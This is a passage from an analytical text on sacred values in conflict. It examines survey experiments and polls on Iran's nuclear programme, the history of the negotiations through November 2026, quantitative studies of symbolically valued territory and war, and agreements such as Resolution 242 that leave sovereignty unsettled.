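The absolutists would need something other than a larger sum. According to an American official quoted by Atran and colleagues, Ariel Sharon realized too late that he should have called the Gaza settlers heroes who were making another sacrifice for Zionism, instead of scolding them for wasting Israel's money and endangering its soldiers. Perhaps an apology or a tribute would also make a later payment easier to accept, as Adenauer's speech seems to have done. The 2007 experiments cannot settle this, because none of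 their deals combined a symbolic concession with money.

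## Iran's nuclear programme as a sacred value

Jerusalem and the West Bank have long had religious meaning, but uranium enrichment is a twentieth-century industrial process, and most Iranians first heard of their country's enrichment plant in 2002. If Iranians now hold enrichment sacred, a sacred value can form within a few years, and money may fail to settle many disputes besides those over holy places and homelands.

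Officials and pollsters often blur the distinction between nuclear energy, uranium enrichment and nuclear weapons. Nuclear energy means power stations such as the one at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations and about 90 per cent for a bomb. Enrichment is at the centre of the dispute because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, though Iran's government denies wanting nuclear weapons. Many countries run power stations on imported fuel, so someone could hold nuclear energy sacred and still accept an end to enrichment.

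### Two experiments with Iranians

Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), in *Emerging sacred values*, surveyed 75 Iranians online and in English, and asked them to forward the link to people they knew. Their average age was 28 and nearly all had a degree. About half said Iran could give up its nuclear programme if the benefits were great enough, and more than a third did not object to giving it up or thought Iran definitely should. Eight people, or 11 per cent, said Iran should not give it up no matter how great the benefits, and the researchers classed them as holding a sacred value.

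Half of the participants read about a deal in which Iran gave up the programme and the United States drastically reduced its military aid to Israel. The other half read the same deal with $40 billion from the European Union added. Because the subject was politically sensitive, all participants predicted how the Iranian people would react instead of giving their own reaction. The eight absolutists predicted far more anger when the deal included money, while the money made no difference to the others' predictions.

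The study had only eight absolutists, so about four saw each version. The gap in predicted anger was 4.65 standard deviations, more than twice the average height gap between men and women. An effect that large from so few people is almost certainly an overestimate. Even so, a Newsweek writer used the study to argue that the programme had become a sacred value for many Iranians, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iranian Nukes* (2010).

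*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reports a much larger test in Farsi. The researchers recruited 1,997 Iranians through email lists and advertisements on Iranian websites. More than 80 per cent were men, over three quarters had a degree and more than 40 per cent lived abroad. The researchers asked 1,418 of them about nuclear energy and the other 579 about nuclear weapons.

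In the basic energy deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programmes and hand over their facilities to the United Nations. Some participants read a version that added $40 billion for Iran, and others read one that threatened more sanctions if Iran refused. The weapons deals followed the same pattern. This time participants both rated their own approval and predicted how angry Iranians would be.

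| | Nuclear energy | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Held it sacred | 14% (193 people) | 13% (75 people) |
| Absolutists' reaction to added money or threats | Less approval, more predicted anger | No significant change |
| Other participants' reaction | No significant change | No significant change |

The energy result resembles the backfire effect among Israelis and Palestinians, but it is modest. If each version went to a third of the absolutists, the test results imply that money or threats lowered their approval by about 0.3 standard deviations and raised predicted anger by about 0.4, less than a tenth of the gap in the first study. The evidence for the fall in approval is also weak (p = 0.04 one-tailed, 0.08 two-tailed), while the evidence for the rise in predicted anger is stronger (p = 0.013).

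Dehghani and colleagues presented this as the first demonstration that threats as well as rewards backfire. But they had combined the money and threat groups after finding no significant difference between them, so the published tests don't show that either money or threats would have backfired alone. The other participants, who had no principled objection to the deal, also reacted in a way that is awkward for bargaining theory. The $40 billion, more than $500 for each Iranian, did not make the deal more attractive to them.

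The experiments leave the contrast between energy and weapons uncertain. The weapons experiment included only 75 absolutists, which gave it roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one for energy. A direct comparison of the two experiments found no statistically significant difference in either anger or approval. Participants' other answers are better evidence of a difference, because participants rated nuclear energy above weapons as a national value, a religious duty and a condition for other countries to treat Iran with respect.

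Absolutists were more common inside Iran than abroad (15 per cent against 10 per cent), and in rural provinces than in the big cities. They were also more religious and closer to the regime. Dehghani and colleagues argue that such a minority can strongly influence decisions. However, the study cannot show that Iran's leaders shared the value, and its questions did not cover enrichment, the activity foreign governments most wanted to stop.

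### Later polls on enrichment and weapons

Pollsters have since asked about enrichment separately, though their results depend on how they find respondents. *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025) used landline interviews with about 1,000 people in September and October 2025, a few months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* (2025), by the research foundation GAMAAN, surveyed 30,372 people in late September. GAMAAN recruited them through Psiphon, a tool for getting round internet censorship, so that they could answer anonymously. Shabtab News' *Poll* (2025) gives GAMAAN's figures on the nuclear questions.

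| Subject | Landline poll | Online poll |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | A majority finds a permanent end unacceptable | 47% would halt it to prevent another war |
| Weapons | A slim majority wants both atomic bombs and nuclear power | 36% support building them, 49% oppose it |

Events cannot explain the gap on weapons, because the two polls took place in the same weeks. People who answer a landline may worry about who is listening, while people who use tools to evade censorship may be more hostile to the government. The second bias may be limited, since *Iran protests 2026*, an article in The Australia Today about GAMAAN's surveys, cites an estimate that 90 per cent of Iranian internet users relied on such tools by 2025.

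CISSM's *Iranian Public Opinion Soon after the Twelve-Day War* (2026) includes a check by the Maryland researchers on the first bias in their landline poll, respondents' caution with interviewers. When asked directly, 51.5 per cent said they trusted the authorities, compared with 44 and 46.5 per cent in two list experiments, which hide individual answers. Caution therefore seems to add 5 to 7.5 points to support for the official line, too little to explain the gap on weapons, although the check misses anyone who refused to be interviewed. The polls also worded their questions differently. In June 2026, after a second and longer war, GAMAAN surveyed 31,450 people for *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (2026). About 59 per cent opposed building weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Large portion of Iranians approve of Benjamin Netanyahu, US-Israeli strikes on regime*.

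The answers on enrichment are easier to reconcile, since the same person can accept a halt that prevents a war and reject a permanent end. In the landline poll, a majority thought that limits like those of 2015 could be acceptable if they expired after some years. Seven in ten also liked a proposed regional consortium whose members would reject nuclear weapons and share enrichment facilities. Someone who held purely national enrichment sacred would be expected to oppose that. Respondents in both polls seem not to have been asked whether any benefit could be large enough, so the polls can't be used to update the 14 per cent figure from 2010.

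### An inalienable right

In 2009 Iran's foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, ruled out any compromise on the nation's "inalienable right" to nuclear technology. Dehghani and colleagues treated such statements as sacred rhetoric, but the phrase also has a legal source. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iran joined in 1970, refers to the "inalienable right" of its members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The article does not mention enrichment. Iran says the right includes enrichment, and the United States has long disagreed.

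Iranian leaders went beyond legal arguments for the nuclear programme. They compared the dispute with the struggle to nationalize Iran's oil in the 1950s, and in 2010 a minister compared sanctions with the boycott of the Prophet Muhammad and his followers in Mecca. Goddard thought political claims of this kind could make a stake indivisible.

The government was more flexible in practice. It suspended enrichment in 2003 and extended the suspension in a 2004 agreement with Britain, France and Germany. The agreement described the suspension as voluntary and not a legal obligation, so Iran could stop the centrifuges without giving up the right to enrich. In August 2005 the Europeans proposed that Iran forgo enrichment for the long term in return for trade and help with nuclear power. Iran called the proposal an insult, as one would expect if the right was sacred, but it also complained that the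 Europeans were offering too little, which sounds more like bargaining.

### What Iran traded in 2015

In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, accepting limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For ten years it was to enrich uranium with only about 5,000 of its 19,000 centrifuges. For fifteen years it was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also accepted intrusive inspections and shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in exchange for natural uranium.

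The agreement left Iran's claimed right to enrich uranium vague. It provides that Iran will "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" under the treaty, and it permits enrichment without calling that a right. Similar vagueness had already let the two governments describe an interim deal in November 2013 differently. President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that the world had recognized their right to enrich, while the American secretary of state, John Kerry, said that it had not.

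The 2015 nuclear agreement is strong evidence against the idea that Iran's leaders regarded the whole programme as sacred. They put most of their centrifuges in storage and sent nearly all their enriched uranium abroad in exchange for material benefits, which would be a taboo trade-off if those things were sacred. The agreement is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that they would not give up enrichment on Iranian soil, because it let them continue enriching and its main limits were due to expire.

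Public reactions also fit the narrower claim. In a CISSM telephone poll in August 2015, a month after the agreement, 89 per cent of Iranian respondents had a favourable view of Mohammad Javad Zarif, the foreign minister who had negotiated it, and 5 per cent had an unfavourable one. If most Iranians had thought he was trading away something sacred, they would probably have been outraged, like the readers of Tetlock's hospital story. His favourable rating had fallen to 49 per cent by October 2025, long after the agreement had collapsed.

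Sanctions did not prevent the deal either, although the 2010 experiment suggested they might. The United States and the European Union tightened them sharply in 2012, and Iran's oil exports roughly halved. The following year Iranians elected Rouhani, who had promised to get sanctions lifted, and the interim deal came within months of his taking office. But at about the same time, the United States had also begun to signal that it could accept limited enrichment, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much the pressure would have achieved without that concession.

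Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, had presented the programme in sacred terms, but he also gave a religious justification for compromising over it. In September 2013 he endorsed "heroic flexibility". The phrase came from the title of a book he had translated about the peace that Hassan, the second Shia imam, made with a rival in the seventh century.

### From the American withdrawal to November 2026

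President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for another year, then exceeded them in steps. It enriched uranium beyond 3.67 per cent in July 2019, to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. For much of this time, it offered to reverse course if the sanctions were lifted.

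In 2025 the United States and Iran were negotiating again, and Washington was demanding an end to enrichment. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

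The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire took effect in April. In June, before signing a memorandum on further talks, Iran insisted that its right to enrich uranium and its enriched stockpile would be on the agenda for any final agreement, as AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US* reports. The memorandum later collapsed, partly over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*.

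The American position has moved too. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, notes that the White House called its opposition to Iranian enrichment a red line in April, but by May Trump was willing to accept a twenty-year suspension. On 9 November she relayed a report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, based on unnamed sources, that Trump had agreed to a Pakistani-Qatari proposal allowing Iran to enrich to 3.67 per cent, the same ceiling as in 2015. Under the proposal, Iran would dilute its 60 per cent uranium and readmit inspectors. In return, it would receive $6 billion to $9 billion of its frozen money, and the United States would end its naval blockade.

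Less than two weeks later the talks had stalled. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* reports that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and not resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, thought the two sides could find a fair formula on enrichment as part of a wider agreement, but he ruled out sending the uranium abroad. Tehran Times' *Iran-US message exchanges continue through Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says* reports that in late November Iran's ambassador to Pakistan described the confrontation as existential but said messages were still passing through Qatar and Pakistan, though more slowly than before.

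Iran's firmest public refusal concerns the stockpile. In October its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said that "not even a tiny bit" of the enriched material would leave the country, and called it national wealth, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells Pakistani mediator it rejects moving enriched uranium out of country* (2026). Iran had sent 11 tonnes of less enriched uranium to Russia eleven years earlier, so either the material has become sacred since then or Iran has other reasons to keep it.

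### Rival explanations

Security is one such reason. A government that can build a bomb quickly may hope to deter an attack, and after two wars Iran has more cause to want deterrence. In the 2025 landline poll, seven in ten respondents said that Iran must become much better armed. But security does not easily explain the 2015 agreement, in which Iran gave up most of its ability to build a bomb quickly. The enrichment it kept preserved skills and equipment that it could use later, so a weaker version of the security explanation is still possible, with the programme serving as a long-term hedge.

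Bargaining leverage explains the years after 2018 better. Iran raised enrichment one step at a time and offered to reverse it, as a government would if it wanted the largest possible concessions in return for restraint. On this view, the stockpile matters more now because the bombing damaged the centrifuges, leaving the uranium as Iran's most valuable nuclear asset. But leverage is useful only if a government will eventually trade it, and over two decades Iran has accepted lost oil sales and later war for the sake of enrichment, losses far greater than the cost of importing fuel.

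The regime may also fear for its survival if it yields. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and rebels overthrew him with Western air support in 2011. That year, Khamenei cited Gaddafi's surrender of his nuclear equipment as a warning. Iran's rulers also risk losing supporters at home. The people who held the programme sacred in 2010 tended to be close to the regime, so a small minority could do serious political damage to leaders who privately regarded enrichment as negotiable.

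Iran's distrust of American commitments, an example of the commitment problem, probably explains the present deadlock best. Iran would find it hard to recover uranium sent to Russia or the United States, whereas an American president can restore sanctions or resume bombing within days. Trump abandoned the 2015 agreement while Iran was complying, and both later wars began during negotiations. According to the Hindustan Times, Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later and war resumed.

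Ordinary Iranians seem to reason similarly. In the landline poll, Gallagher and colleagues found that three quarters of respondents thought Trump had used the 2025 talks to buy time for an attack. Half wanted Iran to stay away from negotiations until it was confident that the United States sought a mutually beneficial agreement, and another three in ten wanted credible assurances against attack first. More than seven in ten said that an acceptable deal must exchange concessions step by step, which suggests that most respondents were not opposed to all trade-offs.

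Distrust explains the experiments less well. In both studies, Dehghani and colleagues asked participants whether the deal seemed intended to mislead Iranians, and controlling for their answers did not change the results. But the participants judged hypothetical deals several years before the United States agreed to a real one and then abandoned it. Distrust also cannot fully explain why Iran insisted on domestic enrichment before 2015, although Iranians had some grounds for doubting foreign suppliers. In the 1970s the Shah's government bought a stake in a French-based enrichment company, but after the 1979 revolution Iran never received the uranium it expected.

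Iran's response to the proposal to dilute its stockpile could help to distinguish these explanations. Diluting all the 60 per cent uranium to 3.67 per cent would leave Iran with roughly eight or nine tonnes, far above the 300 kilograms allowed in 2015, so the United States would have to accept a looser limit than it once had. Iran would keep its "national wealth" but lose most of its ability to build a bomb quickly. A government that wanted the uranium mainly for security or leverage should therefore object to dilution almost as much as to export. If Iran readily agreed to dilute all of it but refused to export any, even with firm guarantees against attack, that would be strong evidence that possession itself had become a matter of principle.

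## Symbolically valued territory and the record of wars

One country's refusal to export uranium has several plausible explanations, and a single case isn't enough to tell which is correct. Political scientists have therefore compared hundreds of territorial disputes to see whether symbolic stakes generally lead to war. Symbolic value might make fighting more frequent, deadlier or longer. The evidence that it makes fighting more frequent is much better than the evidence that it makes wars longer.

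### How researchers score a territory

The largest collection of disputes comes from the Issue Correlates of War project, which began in the late 1990s. *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001* (Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay 2017) describes the project's worldwide list of territorial claims between states. A claim counts only if someone who speaks for a state on foreign policy, such as a president or foreign minister, demands sovereignty over a specific piece of land that another state holds. The list excludes general calls for living space, complaints about how a neighbour treats a minority, and independence movements such as Chechnya's. It includes claims that never led to a threat of force, so researchers can compare violent disputes with peaceful ones.

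Coders then ask six questions about each territory. To measure its tangible value, they ask whether it has valuable resources, whether its location is strategic and whether anyone lives there. To measure its intangible salience, they ask whether a state claims the land as part of its homeland rather than as a colony, whether the state has a religious, ethnic or similar connection to the land or its people, and whether it has governed the land within the past two centuries. For each of the two states, every "yes" adds one point, so the tangible and intangible scales both run from 0 to 6 and the total from 0 to 12.

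Argentina and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Zellman and Fox (2020), in *Defending the Faith*, give the islands as an example of territory with high tangible value. Their intangible scale records whether a reason for valuing the land exists, but doesn't measure how much people care about it. A plain reading of the rules would give the islands about four points on this scale, because Argentina claims them as homeland and says it governed them before 1833, while Britain governs them now and shares an identity with the islanders. The islands could therefore score higher for material than for symbolic value, although Argentina's invasion is hard to explain without national feeling.

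The data contain 843 claims, of which 107 were still open at the end of 2001. The challenger, the state demanding the land, regarded it as homeland in 77 per cent of claims, and the state holding it did so in 67 per cent. Only about a third of challengers had an identity tie to the land. The holder had governed it in 97 per cent of claims. An ordinary border dispute between neighbours therefore scores three of the six intangible points even if no shrine or battlefield is involved, and the average claim scores 3.5. A high score is much weaker evidence of a sacred value than the survey answers of moral absolutists, since it does not show that a government would refuse to trade.

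### How often claims turn violent

Frederick and colleagues matched the claims with militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They counted only disputes in which a state tried to change who held the territory. By that measure, 42 per cent of the claims became militarized and 28 per cent led to deaths. Both rates were higher for more valuable territory.

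| Total value of the territory | Claims | Led to a militarized dispute | Led to a fatal dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 85 | 18% | 7% |
| Moderate (5–7) | 356 | 35% | 19% |
| High (8–12) | 402 | 53% | 40% |

These figures combine material and intangible value. A territory with the maximum score for material value needs only two intangible points to reach the top group, fewer than an ordinary border quarrel receives. The comparison is also skewed towards longer claims, which have more years in which a militarized dispute can occur. If every claim had a 3.4 per cent chance of such a dispute each year, 29 per cent of claims that lasted ten years would have at least one, compared with 82 per cent of those that lasted fifty.

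A yearly analysis avoids the second problem. In *Bones of Contention*, Hensel, Mitchell and colleagues studied 191 territorial claims in the Americas and Western Europe, along with claims over rivers and maritime zones. Their value scale used slightly different indicators but again combined tangible and intangible value. The chance of a militarized dispute in a given year rose from about 1 per cent at the bottom of the scale to about 5 per cent at the top.

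Hensel and Mitchell (2005), in *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims*, separated material from intangible value for the same 191 claims. They found that claims with high intangible salience were significantly more likely to lead to militarized disputes and wars. The fivefold rise in *Bones of Contention* roughly indicates the size of these effects, but part of it reflects material value.

### More fighting and more agreements

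Hensel and Mitchell found that states were much more likely to reach peaceful agreements over territory they valued for intangible reasons, although the researchers had also expected such value to make peaceful settlement harder.

This fits poorly with a simple theory of indivisibility, which predicts that two states should fight more and agree less when symbolic value leaves them no settlement that both prefer to war. If symbolic land were merely important, one would expect both more fighting and more agreement. Haiti claims Navassa Island from the United States, but the island has no military or economic value and neither government has much reason to act. By contrast, a government under pressure to recover a lost homeland has to do something, and talks usually risk fewer lives and resources than force. *The ICOW Territorial Claims Data Set* records 205 militarized disputes and 1,004 peaceful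 attempts at settlement across 191 claims that lasted a combined 6,052 years, or about one militarized dispute for every thirty years of a claim and one peaceful attempt for every six.

Data sets that begin with wars miss most of this diplomacy. In *Bones of Contention*, only 8 per cent of the peaceful attempts to settle claims over land, rivers and seas began during a militarized dispute or war. A researcher who studied symbolic disputes only after fighting began could easily conclude that the parties had never negotiated.

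A defender of indivisibility could reply that more talks will produce more agreements even if each round is no more likely to succeed. A better reply is that the agreements may not have been about dividing the land. The project also counts talks about whether to send the dispute to an arbitrator and talks about using the land without deciding who owns it. Two governments that would never split sovereignty can still agree on fishing or navigation. The Japanese survey found a similar difference between owning an island and using it. The project's finding therefore suggests that symbolic stakes leave something to negotiate, but it doesn't show whether governments will divide sovereignty.

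Symbolic value can make land harder to give up, but it may also make a dispute easier to settle by easing the commitment problem. Shelef and Koo (2021), in *Homelands and Nationalism*, point out that a homeland has limits, so a government that demands only its homeland can more credibly promise to stop there. Stalin could not give the Finns that assurance in 1939. Making concessions to a neighbour is less frightening when its own nationalists agree on where their homeland ends.

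The result may not hold outside the Americas and northern and western Europe, the only regions for which the project had released data on peaceful settlements by late 2019. Claims in Asia and the Middle East, which include the disputes over Kashmir and Jerusalem, were more likely to become militarized.

### Lost homelands and demands for self-rule

Nadav Shelef's *Unequal Ground* (2015) examines whether losing part of a homeland makes conflict more likely than losing other land. Shelef took every new international border drawn between 1945 and 1996, except those resulting from decolonization, and searched translated news broadcasts for how leaders spoke about the land on the other side. He coded the land as homeland if leaders called it that, demanded reunification, described the border as a partition or amputation, or said that the other state was occupying the land.

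Shelef gave the results in an article for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public.

| After a new border | Homeland cut off | No homeland cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Violent international conflict | 61% | 43% |
| War between the two states | 19% | 7% |

The differences stayed about the same size, at roughly 20 and 11 points, when he controlled for earlier conflict, the presence of ethnic kin, the land's economic and military value, and the two states' alliances, regimes and relative strength. Even so, four fifths of the borders that cut through a homeland did not lead to a war between the two states.

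Leaders may speak of occupation because they are already in conflict. Shelef partly addressed this by controlling for earlier conflict. He also repeated the test with a second measure, whether members of the same ethnic group had lived in the territory before the border was drawn, and again found more conflict where a border divided a homeland. Later fighting could not have changed that measure, but the result could also reflect states going to war to protect their ethnic kin without caring much about the land.

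Attachment to a homeland can also fade. Shelef and Koo note that few German nationalists still claim the land east of the Oder and Neisse rivers, which Germany lost after the Second World War. A coder who looks for past German rule or settlement will keep recording an attachment that has largely gone. Shelef's *How Homelands Change* criticizes quantitative studies, including his own earlier one, for treating homelands as fixed. According to Shelef and Koo, conflict over lost land declines after people stop describing it as homeland. If that change in language causes the decline, symbolic value matters even when the land and its history stay the same. But leaders may also stop mentioning land because they have already decided not to fight for it.

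Demands for self-rule within a state fall outside the claims data. Kelle (2017), in *To Claim or Not to Claim*, compared ethnic groups that demanded self-determination with groups that did not. Her measure of symbolic value covered four sources of attachment:

- a former kingdom or lost autonomy;
- sacred sites and other religious ties;
- the land's place in the group's culture or way of life;
- dispossession or forced resettlement.

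In Kelle's main test, land counted as symbolic if at least two of these applied. Symbolic value predicted demands considerably better than material or strategic value did. Strategic value also made demands more likely, but the result for material value was not robust. To explain the effect of symbolic value, Kelle argues that shared attachment to land makes a group more cohesive and so easier to mobilize.

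Kelle coded a source of value only if it had existed before the group made its demand, so leaders could not have invented it afterwards. This does not remove every bias, because coders can find only what someone has written down, and a group that has campaigned for self-rule for decades has probably published more about its old kingdoms and holy mountains than a quiet group. The study also explains demands rather than wars, and many groups pursue their demands peacefully.

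Zellman and Fox tested whether states that strongly support a single official religion and restrict the others are especially likely to fight over symbolic land. From 1990 to 2001, these states started more militarized territorial disputes than secular states did, but because of the land's material value rather than its symbolic value, which Zellman and Fox had not expected. The test covers only 39 separate militarized disputes, so a few cases could change the result. It is still a reason not to assume that a religious government's wars are about holy places.

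### Whether the fighting is deadlier

A claim can lead to deaths by producing more confrontations or by making each one more dangerous. Among claims that became militarized, deaths occurred in 40 per cent of those over low-value territory, 54 per cent over moderate-value territory and 74 per cent over high-value territory. The measure of value again combines material and symbolic value, and the low-value figure is based on only 15 claims.

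Hensel and Mitchell offer more direct evidence for the role of symbolic value. According to Shelef and Koo's summary, material value affects low-level militarized disputes, while intangible value has a stronger effect on fatal disputes and wars. A government may send a patrol boat to protect a fishery, for example, but hesitate to lose soldiers over it. Shelef's figures show a similar pattern. If every war in his data also counts as a violent conflict, about one in six conflicts became a war when no homeland was lost, compared with almost one in three when part of a homeland was lost.

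The long-run trend is a reason for caution, because new claims have become more symbolic but less likely to lead to deaths. Their average intangible score rose from 2.9 in the nineteenth century to 4.2 after 1990. Of the claims that began between 1900 and 1945, 33 per cent led to deaths, compared with 13 per cent of those that began after 1990. The real decline is probably smaller, since the newest claims had at most twelve years to turn deadly before the data end. Even so, other changes in world politics can outweigh any danger that symbolic value adds.

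### Whether the wars last longer

The 191 territorial claims in Hensel and Mitchell's study lasted about 32 years on average, but most of those years passed without fighting. Symbolic value could prolong a claim for generations without prolonging any of the wars over it. It could even shorten those wars, if a government that has recovered its homeland has no reason to fight on.

The evidence that symbolic territory makes wars between states last longer is thin. Zellman and Fox cite a 2012 study by Henne, who found that conflicts between strongly religious and strongly secular states lasted longer and were more violent than other interstate conflicts. But that study compares types of government, so the land in dispute may have had no symbolic value.

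The best-known related evidence comes from civil wars. In *Fighting with Faith* (2007), Isak Svensson examined conflicts between governments and rebel groups from 1989 to 2003. If either side had made explicitly religious demands, the conflict was significantly less likely to end in a negotiated settlement. It made no difference whether the two sides belonged to different religions. The parties' demands seem to have mattered more than their religious identities, which fits Goddard's view that political claims make a stake indivisible.

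But Svensson's result is about how civil wars end, not how long they last. A war without a settlement can still end quickly if one army wins. Many religious demands are also about law and government, such as introducing Islamic law, rather than territory. And rebels who settle often have to disarm and then trust the government, while a state that makes peace keeps its army. Religious demands may therefore matter less, or differently, in wars between states.

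Attachment to a homeland may not explain why a civil war over it lasts a long time. Fearon found in a 2004 study that civil wars between a minority living on its traditional land and migrants with government support tend to last especially long. He attributed this largely to a commitment problem, since a government that promises autonomy while it is weak may revoke that autonomy once it recovers.

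### What came first, the value or the conflict

Leaders may add symbolic claims to a dispute once fighting has begun. Shelef and Koo note that some scholars think leaders can attach symbolic value to land so easily that this value explains little. Zellman and Fox reply that such appeals work poorly unless the public already knows them, so leaders can strengthen an existing attachment more easily than they can create one. If leaders do strengthen an attachment during a war, a researcher who measures it then will overstate how strong it was beforehand.

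The scoring can produce the same error without any propaganda. Prussia did not govern Alsace before Germany took it from France in 1871. When France recovered it after the First World War, Germany could count it as a former possession, so under the project's rules the 1871 conquest would have raised the territory's intangible value. The project scores each claim year by year, so researchers can use values from before a conflict. But its summary for each claim records the highest score from any year, and researchers who compare claims using that summary may mistake a consequence of fighting for a cause.

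Coders can also infer a territory's value from the fact that states fought over it. A famous war leaves speeches, memoirs and histories that explain why the land mattered, while a border settled quietly may leave only a map and a treaty. Coders who know how a dispute ended may also read ambiguous statements differently. Clear rules reduce the problem, but the questions about homeland and identity leave more room for judgement than those about former possession and population, which leave little.

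Easy disputes end early, so they contribute few years to the data, as in the earlier example of disputes that seem to harden with age. This may hide part of the effect of symbolic value. If governments quickly settle most quarrels over pasture or fishing, the material claims that remain are unusually difficult, and symbolic claims look less dangerous by comparison. Other disputes never enter the data because officials fix the boundary before a minister makes a claim. Idle claims may hide still more of the effect. Politicians can maintain a symbolic claim for decades without intending to act on it, and those quiet years lower the average rate of conflict for symbolic claims.

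Something else may cause both the symbolic claim and the conflict. Watanabe and Enterline (2025), in *The die is cast*, studied how 209 claims in Asia and Oceania began. Claims that grew out of an incursion, a loss of territory or national independence were significantly more likely to become militarized than other claims. Losing land leaves a state with both a former possession to mourn and an enemy. A shift in power can also produce both symbolic demands and conflict. According to *Territorial Gains and Losses*, rising states come to feel entitled to more than they have, declining states measure every offer against what they used to have, and both may end up making all-or-nothing demands. Since a large shift in power can cause war by itself, such demands could accompany wars that they did little to cause.

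Kikuta (2026), in *Claimability in International Relations*, comes closer to a natural experiment. He mapped areas that more than one state could claim under international norms, whether or not any state had done so, and combined the map with records of more than 600,000 exploratory oil and gas wells. Once a company has drilled a given number of wells, whether it finds a giant field is largely a matter of luck. Discoveries in general had no significant effect on military conflict between states, but discoveries in areas that more than one state could claim raised the likelihood of conflict by 11.69 percentage points, and the effect lasted for decades.

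Oil and gas are easy to divide, but the result does not clearly favour material explanations, because discoveries in these areas did not increase fuel production or government revenue. They did increase the military strength of the states concerned, which fits the argument that sharing a valuable stake can cost more in armaments than fighting over it. Kikuta also suggests that people come to see oil and gas as national wealth that their country must not share. He bases this on a comparison of two gas fields in the East China Sea, Pinghu and Chunxiao, so the evidence for this symbolic explanation is much weaker than the evidence that luck in drilling leads to conflict.

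## Agreements that leave sovereignty unsettled

States can reach peaceful agreements over symbolically valued land without deciding who owns it. Governments can avoid that question in several ways. Commentators tend to call them all "ambiguity" or "shelving," but each removes a different obstacle to a bargain.

Constructive ambiguity is wording that each side can read as consistent with its own claim. The United States and China used it for Taiwan in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, and negotiators treated Iran's right to enrich uranium similarly in 2013. Shelving is an agreement to leave a sovereignty claim undecided while cooperating on other matters. The parties can do this in clear language. In a freeze, they also agree that their later acts will not strengthen or weaken anyone's legal claim. They can also split the functions of sovereignty, so that administration, access, policing and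 legal title do not all belong to the same party.

| Device | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | The need for a leader to admit giving something up | Disagreement about what each side owes the other |
| Shelving | The veto that one dispute holds over cooperation on others | Each side's freedom to improve its position on the ground |
| Freezing legal effects | The fear that cooperating will weaken a claim in law | Changes in military strength and physical control |
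| Splitting functions | The need for one party to have everything | Disputes over where one function ends and another begins |

In the running example, the bargaining range disappeared once each leader faced a political penalty of 0.15 for compromising. Suppose the two states share the use of an island and leave sovereignty over it unsettled, which cuts each penalty to 0.05. A, which expects 0.48 from war, then needs 0.53, and B, which expects 0.32, needs 0.37, so both would accept any split that gives A between 0.53 and 0.63. But none of these devices provides a way to enforce the agreement, so it lasts only while both sides prefer keeping it to breaking it.

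### The rival readings of Resolution 242

In November 1967, five months after Israel captured Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights, the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242. The English text called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Arab governments had wanted "all the territories", but British and American diplomats kept both "all" and "the" out.

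Israel has argued that Security Council Resolution 242 allows it to keep some of the land it captured in 1967, citing the reference to "secure and recognized boundaries". Arab governments have argued that Israel must withdraw from all of it, citing the French version, which can mean "from the occupied territories", and the preamble, which calls the acquisition of territory by war inadmissible. The two sides also disagreed about whether withdrawal or peace should come first.

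The wording of Security Council Resolution 242 let Israel, Egypt and Jordan accept the same text without conceding anything to each other. It did not bring them closer to agreeing on borders, and each side could now accuse the other of defying the Security Council. In 1973 Egypt and Syria went to war to recover land that, on the Arab reading of the resolution, Israel was already obliged to return.

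UN Security Council Resolution 242 did help in one case. Its ambiguity helped bring Israel and Egypt into negotiations, but they then had to remove that ambiguity. Their 1979 peace treaty, which was based on the resolution, specified the border, the zones where each side had to limit its forces and the dates of withdrawal. Menachem Begin afterwards maintained that Israel had met the resolution's demand for withdrawal by leaving Sinai, which gave him a reason not to discuss another border.

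A clearer resolution would probably not have passed, so it would be unfair to blame the missing words for the rest of the conflict. The disagreement continues. In 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel must end its presence in the occupied Palestinian territory as rapidly as possible, and Israel rejected the opinion.

### Freezing claims in Antarctica

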